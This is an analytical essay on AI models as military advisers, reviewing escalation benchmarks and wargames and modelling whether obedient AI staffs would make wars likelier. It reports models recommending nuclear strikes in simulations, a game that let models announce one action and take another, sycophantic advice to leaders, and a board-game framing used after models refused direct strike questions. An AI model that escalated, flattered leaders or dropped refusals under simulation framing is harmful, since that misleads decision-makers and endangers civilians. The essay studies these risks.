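The newest benchmark on escalation, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covers nuclear crises. The researchers wrote 76 scenarios and asked eight models what a nuclear-armed state should do. The options were no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models, and nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model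 recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The researchers collected no human answers.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a game in which other models launched readily. Nine models advised a fictional country that had nuclear weapons and whose opponent had none. According to the prompt, the country's leadership expected to win, and a launch would bring immediate victory with no retaliation. The prompt didn't mention civilians. Each model faced the final decision 30 times in each of three situations.

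| Model, prompted in English | Losing | Level | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

In the last column the country would have won without launching.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had models play the leaders themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash fought 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could announce one action but take another. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or went further in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the game's random accidents escalated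 its already extreme choices.

No model in Payne's games chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. Payne finds this alarming, but it is partly a result of the rules. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, whereas in a real crisis both sides usually have a settlement they would prefer to war. The games also had no human players, so it is unclear whether people would have conceded more under the same rules.

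The earlier *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 400 scenarios. When the only options were to use force or not, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet escalated least. This benchmark had no human comparison either.

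None of these studies separates initiation from escalation. One "escalation" scenario in the 2025 benchmark concerns a state that has rejected a border treaty and is considering sending troops into the disputed area. Nobody has used force yet, so sending them would start a militarized dispute. The nuclear benchmark covers crises and conflicts together. Chupilkin's test covers only initiation, but its scores are hard to compare with Payne's rates of nuclear use because the two studies used different models and rules. To find out whether models resemble the officer who opposes a war and then asks for more troops, researchers would have to ask the same model about the same conflict before and after the fighting began.

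### Models beside people

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with student teams at American universities. The students had played four training simulations, including crises over Taiwan, the Middle East and the Arctic, and the models received the same briefings and options. In the first round, the models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Each decision had three to six options, so guessing at random would have matched the students about as often.

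That is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because the study did not measure how often two student teams would have agreed with each other. The study shows more clearly that the models' actions became significantly more severe from the first round to the second, with the largest increase in Mistral 3 and the smallest in Qwen 3.5-Plus. The students also escalated moderately. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even as those choices became harsher.

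The worry that AI would escalate crises goes back to two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that every model escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to give the answers people prefer. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The systems in both studies are now several generations old. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues got similar results to Rivera's with 12 later models, but those models are also out of date.

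### What a game can show about advice

The best reason to test models with games is that researchers can change one sentence of the prompt and see how the answers change, which they cannot do in a real crisis. How often models launch in these games reveals much less about what a model would tell a president. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that launches in the game might therefore refuse to help with a real launch, or might help if an official described the task as a simulation.

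Fixed options also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues reran some of the nuclear scenarios with "none of the above" added, models picked it in 19 percent of the escalation answers. They tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, which is closer to what a human adviser would say. A deployed system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change the answer.

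Small changes in the wording of a prompt have large effects on how much a model escalates. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the Rivera experiment with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking it to write private notes on de-escalation before each move cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, and asking it to balance its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions cut the score by 28 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security work are premature. Their result shows that careful users can reduce escalation, at least in one small model, but careless or determined users can increase it just as easily. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out all its analysis in English, it launched in 93 percent of the games it was already winning, up from 40 percent. When told to reason in Japanese instead, it launched in 37 percent.

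Models' answers also depend on the role they are given. In the nuclear benchmark, models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since real states have different nuclear doctrines. Payne's models received descriptions of the leaders they played, one of whom was unpredictable and comfortable with risk, so some of their aggression may have come from following those descriptions. The tests don't show how much it matters whether a model plays a leader or an adviser, because no model faced the same crisis in both roles.

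Whoever writes a model's instructions can steer its advice, even unintentionally, as an officer can steer a leader's decision by choosing which options the leader sees.

### Do models have a leaning of their own?

Different models reliably behave differently when given identical prompts. In the nuclear benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on escalation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found that the choice of model was the main predictor of how legally and morally risky the recommended targets were. A government's choice of model therefore affects the advice it will tend to get, much as a president's choice of secretary of defense does.

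The tendency does not carry over well from one task to another. GPT-5.2 almost never recommended using nuclear weapons in the nuclear benchmark, but it launched them in every one of Touchent's English games. In Payne's games, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time without a deadline and 100 percent of the time with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may explain some of the difference. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose both "no escalation" and nuclear use more often than any other model, and it turned down about 70 percent of arms control agreements. A single hawkishness score, like the ones Jost and Kertzer's team calculated for American officials, would not describe its behavior.

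Models also give different answers when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who wants that recommendation and asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting it at least once, and can then forward only that answer.

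Current models have leanings on the use of force, but the prompt affects their advice more than those leanings do. Human hawks, by contrast, usually remain hawkish when a question is rephrased. The evidence does not support calling current models hawks or doves in general, and a newer model may differ from its predecessor.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy comes partly from training. Developers ask people which answers are better and train the model to produce more answers like those. People sometimes prefer a polished answer that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't, so the model learns to agree. *Institutional AI* (2026), which reviews the research, reports that larger models and more training of this kind can make the problem worse. It adds that once a model has inferred what the user believes, it may express too much confidence in that belief.

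In the earlier bargaining example, war is worth 50 to state A's leader, so he should accept an offer of 55. But if he hints that he wants to fight and his AI model raises its estimate of his chance of winning from 60 to 70 percent, war appears to be worth 60 and he turns the offer down.

A model can be sycophantic without saying anything false. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms of sycophancy, including leaving out a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable, deferring to the user when the model should engage critically, and abandoning a correct position because the user pushed back without a new argument. A memorandum on a planned invasion could describe the enemy's army accurately but leave out who would govern the country afterwards, and checking it for false statements would not reveal the omission.

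Suppose half of the plans a leader considers would work. A candid adviser approves 80 percent of the good plans and rejects 80 percent of the bad ones, so a plan it approves has an 80 percent chance of working. A sycophantic adviser has the same judgment, but when the leader likes a plan, it turns half of its rejections into approvals. It therefore approves 90 percent of the good plans and 60 percent of the bad ones, and a plan it approves has only a 60 percent chance of working. A plan it rejects still has an 80 percent chance of failing, as with the candid adviser, but it warns the leader about only 40 percent of the bad plans instead of 80 percent.

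A leader who knew this could give less weight to the model's approval. But *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of AI advice on personal matters, found that sycophancy made people trust the models more. It also points out that developers have little incentive to fix sycophancy, because people enjoy using systems that agree with them.

It is uncertain whether models are as sycophantic about war plans as they are about personal problems, because the crisis tests did not compare answers with and without a leader's stated preference. Touchent told every model that its leadership expected to win, and the nuclear benchmark included a local official's opinion in all its arms control scenarios, but neither had a version without that information.

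### How far people defer to machines

The effect of a model's advice also depends on whether people follow it. People may rely on a machine too much (automation bias) or reject its advice when it is right (algorithm aversion). *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew more.

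Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed that advice to switch to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference to them.

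Both groups also seemed to reject correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but that figure probably overstates their distrust. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. The number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the "rejections" seem to include people who already had the right answer and no reason to switch.

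It would be risky to conclude that generals will handle AI well. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The task is also much easier to check than a war plan, because a cadet can compare an aircraft's tail with a picture, while a president has no similar way to check whether an occupation will succeed. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A model that gives good advice for years could therefore be more dangerous when it is wrong.

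Officials may also hold back in response to AI. In a simulated crisis that Whyte (2025) ran with American national security decision-makers, participants were wary of overstepping and reluctant to act assertively when AI seemed to be shaping events. A tool with a limited supporting role did not have that effect. Too little trust in a system can also be deadly, as in 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

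### Would a model say that a plan will fail?

None of these studies gave a model a bad war plan that a leader favoured and asked for its opinion, so the evidence is indirect. The models Chupilkin tested were much less likely to choose to fight when the forecast gave a low chance of success, so a model whose briefing papers give poor odds will probably take them into account. But Chupilkin supplied the odds, and leaders often go wrong because their forecast is too optimistic or addresses the wrong question.

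The models in Payne's games had to make their own forecasts, and they sometimes identified a danger without acting on it. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a nuclear strike, but still predicted only a threat. GPT-5.2 launched the strike that turn, which ended the game. In another, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn. A leader who received that reasoning as a memorandum would have read a recommendation to escalate despite the warning in its analysis.

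A current model would probably tell a leader that a plan was likely to fail if the leader asked neutrally and the evidence was in the model's files. It is less likely to do so if the leader has made a preference clear or asks only for help carrying out the plan. Instructions can help, as Elbaum and Panter found when they asked for notes on de-escalation, but someone has to want the answer enough to ask for it. A leader set on air strikes would have little reason to ask a model for an estimate like the one General Ridgway's staff made of a ground war in Indochina.

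## Would leaders with obedient AI staffs go to war more often?

An obedient AI staff would remove officers' own preferences from the decision to fight. Leaders would go to war more often if their officers had been restraining them, and less often if their officers had been pushing for war. The size of the change would depend on how difficult it had been to overrule the officers, and on whether the AI was honest with the leaders.

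Nobody seems to have compared how often leaders would fight with and without human advisers. The closest work is on related questions. *The New Unequal Dialogue* (Echevarria, 2020) considers how AI analysis might shift influence between officers and civilians, and *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of articles on AI and decisions to go to war. Without such a comparison, any answer depends on inferences from how human officers behave and on worked examples, whose numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

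### A leader with nobody to overrule

In the earlier example, a government was choosing between staying out of a conflict, a limited operation worth 3 to its civilians, and a large one worth 2. Suppose that overruling reluctant officers would take 4 off the value of either operation to the leader, through leaks, awkward testimony and lost public support. The limited operation is now worth −1 to him and the large one −2, so he stays out. An obedient AI staff doesn't leak or testify, so the limited operation is worth 3 to him again and he orders it.

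The result reverses when officers are more hawkish than the leader. Suppose war is worth −1 to the leader, but refusing officers who want it carries a penalty of 3. He goes to war because −1 is better than −3. With an obedient staff, he can refuse without penalty, so he stays out. Japanese cabinets in the 1930s faced an extreme form of this pressure. Young naval officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in 1932, and later ministers knew they could be killed for opposing the military.

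In general, let *v* be the value of a war to the leader, *r* what he loses by overruling officers who oppose it, and *h* what he loses by refusing officers who want it. With human officers, he fights if *v* is greater than *r* − *h*. With an obedient staff, he fights if *v* is greater than 0. Replacing the officers changes his decision only when *v* lies between 0 and *r* − *h*. In these examples, a leader who values a war at 20 would fight with either staff, and one who values it at −20 would stay out with either.

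For new American wars, *r* is probably larger than *h*. American officers have usually been at least as cautious as civilians, and their opposition seems to influence presidents and the public more than their support does. So even if officers favoured new wars as often as they opposed them, replacing them might still lead to a few more wars. But the survey experiments by Golby and his colleagues did not measure what a president loses by refusing a war that officers want. In a country where the army can remove the government, a leader who refused could lose much more than an American president would.

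### An honest machine and a pleasing one

Now suppose the leader misjudges the odds. He believes the limited operation has a 50 percent chance of success and the large one 90 percent, but the true chances are 10 and 60 percent. The limited operation is therefore worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, and the large one 0.6 × 10 − 7 = −1. A candid AI tells him this, and he stays out. A sycophantic AI confirms his beliefs, and he starts a war he would have rejected had he known the true odds. *Digital Yes‐Men* (Kwik 2025) describes sycophancy as an emerging risk in military planning tools.

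Resistant officers would have kept him out of this war even if he didn't believe them. But they would also have kept him out if the odds had been as good as he thought. Suppose he considers ten such plans that all look good to him, but only five are. With resistant officers, he fights no wars. With a candid AI, he fights five and gains 3 from each on average. With a pleasing AI, he fights all ten, gaining 3 from each good one and losing 1 on each bad one.

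In this example, the leader therefore fights more wars with a truthful machine than with resistant officers, although he would have chosen each war knowing the odds. The pleasing machine also leaves him better off on average than the officers did, with a total of 10 instead of 0, and would do so whenever more than a quarter of his plans were sound. These totals count only what the leader values, so they leave out most of the harm to the people he attacks.

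Candid advice can also lead to war. A reluctant officer might tell the leader that the chances are 10 and 60 percent when they are really 50 and 90. If the leader believes the officer, the leader stays out without having to overrule anyone. A candid AI would give the true figures, and the leader would go to war.

| Situation before the war | Human officers | Candid obedient AI | Pleasing obedient AI |
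|---|---|---|---|
| War is worth 3, and overruling officers costs 4 | Peace | War | War |
| The leader thinks war is worth 3, but it is worth −1, and overruling officers costs 4 | Peace | Peace | War |
| War is worth 3, but officers persuade the leader that it is worth −1 | Peace | War | War |
| War is worth −1, and refusing officers who want it costs 3 | War | Peace | Peace |

In the table, the pleasing AI is assumed to repeat whatever the leader was inclined to believe before anyone advised him. It would also agree with a leader inclined towards peace, even when his country was in real danger.

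### Enlarging a war

Obedient staffs could make leaders more likely to start wars but less likely to escalate them. Once troops are in the field, the leader in the example prefers the limited operation, worth 3 to him, to the large one, worth 2, but his officers want the large one. If refusing their request for more troops lowers his payoff by 2, the limited operation is worth only 1, so he escalates. An obedient staff doesn't request more troops for reasons of its own, so he keeps the war limited.

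An obedient staff has the opposite effect when the leader wants to escalate and his officers don't. General Caine reportedly did not want to escalate in July 2026. Suppose the limited operation goes badly and its chance of success falls to 30 percent. It is then worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 to the leader, who still values the large operation at 2. Officers who doubt that more force will work can hold him back if overruling them would reduce his payoff by more than 1. With an obedient staff he escalates, unless the staff is also candid and persuades him that more force is unlikely to work.

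The evidence on officers and escalation is weak, so it is harder to predict how replacing them with AI would affect escalation. The effect may also depend on which officers the AI replaces. An AI that took over requests for force from an eager field commander might restrain a war, while one that replaced hesitant chiefs might enlarge it.

### How the other country responds

In the bargaining example, state A has a 60 percent chance of winning, war costs each side 10, and both sides prefer peace if A gets between 50 and 70. Suppose A holds 52, and his officers' resistance accounts for 8 of the 10 that war costs A's leader. An obedient staff would cut his cost to 2, raising the value of war to him from 50 to 58, so he would rather fight than keep 52.

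Both sides would still be better off with any deal that gives A between 58 and 70 than with a war. B can therefore avoid a war by giving up 6, which would leave it with 42, compared with the 30 it expects from fighting. If B understands what has changed in A, it will probably make a concession.

If B is unsure whether A's cost has fallen to 2, it may risk war. Let *q* be the probability B assigns to that fall. If B refuses to concede, it keeps 48 when A is bluffing and fights a war worth 30 to it when A is not, for an average of 48 − 18*q*. When *q* is below one third, this average is more than the 42 B would get by conceding, so B will hold firm, and A will attack if its staff really is obedient.

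Obedient staffs might make this mistake more common, because human officers reveal a lot about their leader. B can read about their objections in the newspapers, and when a leader publicly overrules a famous general, B learns that he is serious. A machine's advice can stay secret. Erskine and Miller argue more broadly that states judge their adversaries' intentions on the assumption that humans are deciding, with human fears and restraint. They describe a scenario by Deeks, one of their contributors, in which an autonomous underwater vehicle cannot recognise a warning shot.

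The lower cost gives A a new reason to attack only if its share is between 50 and 58. If A already held 60, it would have no new reason to attack, and B would find it harder to take anything away, because a leader whose cost is 2 would fight once his share fell to 58, while one whose cost is 10 would let it fall almost to 50. Obedience therefore makes a country more dangerous if it is dissatisfied with its share, but it also helps a satisfied country keep what it has.

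If B also acquires an obedient staff and its cost falls to 2, the bargaining range shrinks to between 58 and 62. A deal exists only if A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by less than the sum of their costs. When each cost was 10, A could be up to 20 percentage points more optimistic than B, but with costs of 2, a gap of more than 4 points rules out a deal. Supporters of AI advice can fairly say that better analysis would narrow such gaps, but it would have to narrow them a great deal, and each side would still have reason to hide its weaknesses from the other.

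B might also attack early if it expected A's new system to improve A's army. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 80 percent and its cost of fighting will be 2. A will then demand at least 78, leaving B with no more than 22, while B could get 30 by fighting now. If only A's cost fell, B would not have this reason to attack, because it could still keep 42.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that the best form of arms control might be for each country to insist that its adversaries keep human control of their military systems, because autonomous systems might pursue military objectives without compassion. In the example, B has a more selfish reason to agree, since it keeps 48 as long as A keeps its officers. A would want something in return for keeping them.

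### Leaders who gain from war

An obedient staff serves the leader, whose interests may differ from his country's. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, measure this difference as political bias, the leader's share of the gains from a war divided by his share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 faces the same balance of gains and losses as the country. A leader's bias is higher if war would bring him plunder, power or re-election, and it can be below 1 if he would lose his job after a defeat.

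In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War destroys 10 percent of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40 percent of the loser's. Each side expects to gain 0.5 × 40 = 20 and lose 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30. An unbiased leader therefore expects to lose 10 by fighting and would pay up to 10 to avoid it. A leader with a bias of *b* gives gains *b* times the weight of losses, so war is worth 20*b* − 30 to him and he wants to attack if *b* is above 1.5. A payment of 10 from an unbiased neighbour is worth 10*b* to him, which is enough to prevent an attack if *b* is at most 3. Above 3, the neighbour would have to pay more than the 10 it would save by avoiding war, so the two countries fight.

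Jackson and Morelli do not discuss AI, but their example can show how officers might prevent a war. Suppose the leader's bias is 4. War is worth 50 to him and a payment of 10 is worth only 40, so he attacks. If overruling his officers would reduce the value of war to him by 15, to 35, he accepts the payment. Replacing the officers with an obedient staff removes that loss, so he attacks. Candid advice from the staff would not stop him, since he already knows the odds and knows that war is bad for his country.

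Officers can be the ones biased toward war. Jackson and Morelli mention that military leaders may gain power from a war or want to keep their troops occupied. An elected leader who replaced such officers with AI would bring the decision closer to the country's interests. A general who runs the country would keep his own bias whatever he did with his staff.

A country might even want a biased leader. In the example, a leader with a bias of 3 who faces an unbiased neighbour collects a payment of 10 without fighting, but if both countries have such leaders, war is unavoidable. Obedient staffs could create a similar temptation, because the only country with such a staff could drive a harder bargain. The advantage is also risky when nobody knows what a future war will be about. If the winner took 60 percent of the loser's wealth instead of 40, the leader with a bias of 3 would value war at 50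 and the payment at 30, so he would fight.

These payments work only if the country receiving them keeps its promise. When it might not, a concession can make an attack more attractive. Jackson and Morelli give a case in which a payment of 8 prevents a war but a payment of 10 does not, because the extra 2 raises the attacker's chance of winning from about a half to three quarters. B's concession of 6 in the earlier bargain might fail for the same reason if it included, say, the hills that protect B's capital.

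### If machines also do the fighting

Leaders who replace their officers with AI may also replace many of their soldiers, and having fewer troops at risk would also make it easier to go to war. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that national leaders who no longer expected body bags to come home would lose a primary barrier to war. Sauer and Schornig (2020), in *Killer drones*, apply the argument to democracies. The interests and norms that are supposed to keep democracies peaceful also make unmanned weapons especially attractive to them, and relying on those weapons may make them more likely to go to war.

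Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, expects machines to make conflict more frequent but less decisive. Leaders would have less need to mobilise political support before fighting. But a country that risked only machines would show little about how much it was willing to suffer, so its opponent would have less reason to give in and the fighting would drag on. He also expects attacks on civilians to become more tempting, because hurting people would remain the surest way to make an opponent suffer. Gartzke deduces all of this from bargaining theory, and he points out that no war without human combatants has ever taken place.

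Machine soldiers would also give human advisers less reason for caution. The officer in the bargaining example counted the cost of war as 25 because his troops would die in it. If drones did the fighting, he might count it as 10 and give the same advice as the leader's other aides. The country could then lose the restraint its generals had provided, even if it kept them all.

Fewer deaths may make escalation less likely, though. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, accepts that drones may make leaders readier to start using force, but argues that they limit escalation in ways that crewed aircraft cannot. A country that loses a drone has no dead pilot to avenge. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump said that he had asked how many people a retaliatory strike would kill, and had called it off when a general told him about 150, which he thought disproportionate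 to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If his account is right, the absence of American deaths mattered, but so did his question about Iranian deaths, which a candid AI could also have answered.

### Able advisers who pose no threat

Some rulers deliberately choose mediocre advisers. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why in a 2011 model of dictators and their viziers. An able minister is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler would succeed, so he is more likely to join one at the right moment. A ruler with many enemies may therefore prefer a less able minister who will stay loyal.

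The same fear can make an army fight badly. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge describes how rulers who worry about coups promote officers for loyalty, restrict their training, centralise command and discourage them from sharing information. Saddam Hussein ran Iraq's army this way for much of its war with Iran in the 1980s, and it fought poorly. It did considerably better in the last years of the war, after he relaxed some of these practices.

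An obedient AI would let a dictator have a capable staff without fearing it. It could also combine information from every agency. Jost thinks leaders often prevent this because well-informed officials threaten them. This is probably the best argument that replacing officers with AI would make some countries less prone to war, since dictators with frightened or incompetent advisers can badly misjudge their chances of winning.

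However, a competent AI could also cause a war by strengthening the army. In the bargaining example, advisers made a deal impossible by putting A's chance of winning at 85 percent instead of 60. A candid and capable AI would correct that mistake. But if it also improved A's army so much that the chance really was 85 percent, and B still believed it was 60, the two countries would go to war anyway, even though A's ruler would be right about the odds.

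A ruler who no longer fears his officers may also take more risks. The unrestrained civilian bosses in Kim's study, who started more disputes than any other kind of ruler, may be the closest historical parallel to leaders with wholly obedient staffs. The comparison is imperfect, because people around a boss are often afraid to tell him the truth, so his record reflects poor information as well as a lack of restraint. A candid AI would improve only the information. Men who become bosses may also have been unusually aggressive to begin with.

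### Whose habits, and whose machine?

An AI system with no aims of its own can still reproduce the views of the officers whose work it was trained on. Suppose developers train a planning system on staff manuals, past estimates and official histories. If the officers who wrote those estimates routinely asked for twice as many troops as they needed, some out of prudence and some to discourage the operation, the system would learn to treat the doubled number as normal. The leader would then get a reluctant officer's estimate from a source he had no reason to suspect. A system trained on the war plans of 1914 would instead have learned that attacking is easy.

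Developers could correct some of this by comparing old estimates with what the operations required. They could not do this for operations that never happened, which are the most likely to have had inflated estimates. For example, nobody knows how many troops it would have taken to stop the fighting in Bosnia in 1993. General-purpose models may also have other leanings, such as the weight an older model gave to domestic support in Chupilkin's study.

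Echevarria expects AI to make officers more influential. He argues that civilian officials could dismiss General Shinseki's estimate for Iraq in 2003 because military advice has always been a matter of opinion. Advice backed by good AI analysis would be harder to question, and politicians who overruled it and turned out to be wrong would face serious consequences. He thinks General McChrystal's 2009 assessment of Afghanistan would have put even more pressure on President Obama if it had come with such analysis. Presidents would keep the legal right to decide but might defer to their officers in practice.

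Echevarria predicts, in effect, that AI will raise both *r* and *h* in the earlier rule. His argument depends on the officers controlling the system and on the system having a record of being right. Planners could build such a record for fuel consumption or repair times, which they can check every week. But wars are too rare and too different from one another for any system to build a comparable record of predicting whether an invasion will succeed. Echevarria also acknowledges that civilians could buy their own analysis, which he thinks would lead to an arms race between rival systems.

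Government agencies may have such a race among themselves. Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of which treat one another as rivals, and that each is likely to use AI for its own purposes. A president in a crisis could receive conflicting assessments from several AI systems. If each system perfectly obeyed the agency that ran it, the agencies' preferences would still shape the assessments through the instructions and data they supplied. This need not be bad for the president, who could compare the assessments, but the president would not have the staff without preferences described in the replacement argument.

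AI advice could affect leaders' decisions about war even if the machine has no preference about war, but the articles that Erskine and Miller introduce differ on how. Vold thinks it could improve leaders' reasoning, partly because machines do not experience exhaustion or strong emotion. Renic fears that leaders who depend on it will not develop the moral and political wisdom to ask the right questions. Erskine and Davis argue that a state that used many such systems would become worse at learning from outside criticism, and so less likely to respect international limits on the use of force.

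### Losing the advisers but keeping the troops

A government is more likely to replace part of its military staff than all of it. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) describes a future in which AI agents work alongside officers, who would learn to build and adapt them. Those officers would keep their own preferences and gain better tools for acting on them.

Complete delegation is unlikely for the gravest decisions. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that some nuclear powers would not hold to such a limit. It cites the Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating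 retaliation, and suggests that weaker states might want something similar, though it grants that delegating to AI could make decisions more rational. Promises of human control mainly concern who gives the order, so a president could keep such a promise and still take all his military advice from AI.

Suppose a leader replaces his military advisers with AI but still sends human soldiers to fight. Their deaths would still matter to their families and to voters, but nobody at the meeting where he decides would have commanded those soldiers or would have to face them afterwards. The AI could estimate how many would die, and the leader alone would decide how much that mattered.

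How much this changes his decisions depends on how much of the resistance came from his advisers. In the bargaining example, officers' resistance added 8 to the leader's cost of war. If only 1 of that came from advisers in the capital, and the rest from commanders who might delay or protest, replacing the advisers raises A's minimum share from 50 to 51, and A still accepts the existing division at 52. If the advisers accounted for 4, the minimum rises to 54, and A no longer accepts that division.

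Resistance that comes only from the troops may also come too late. An adviser can object before the leader commits to war, but a brigade commander learns of the decision only when the order arrives. Suppose the leader expects the limited operation to have a 50 percent chance of success, but the troops' reluctance cuts the chance to 10 percent. He then starts a war that he thinks is worth 3 but is actually worth −1. To prevent this, a candid AI would have to predict how willing the leader's army was to fight, and soldiers have good reason to hide their reluctance from a system that reports to him.

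Dismissing the officers might also remove the people best able to notice the AI's mistakes. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did. Kahn and colleagues think training, including training in making decisions with AI, may explain the difference, though they cannot prove it. A leader with no military staff would have few people with such training to ask for a second opinion.

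*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* asks whether military AI can leave room for the kind of human disobedience that helped prevent nuclear war. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer who in 1983 reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a false alarm. But Soviet leaders did not want to start a nuclear war by mistake, so Petrov did what they would have wanted. An obedient AI that was as good at recognising the error would have done the same.

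Obedience would remove a different protection, the chance that someone will hesitate over an order the leader really means. In August 1974, during the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House. Nixon gave no such order, so nobody knows whether the commanders would have checked with Schlesinger first, but an AI obedient to the president would not have.
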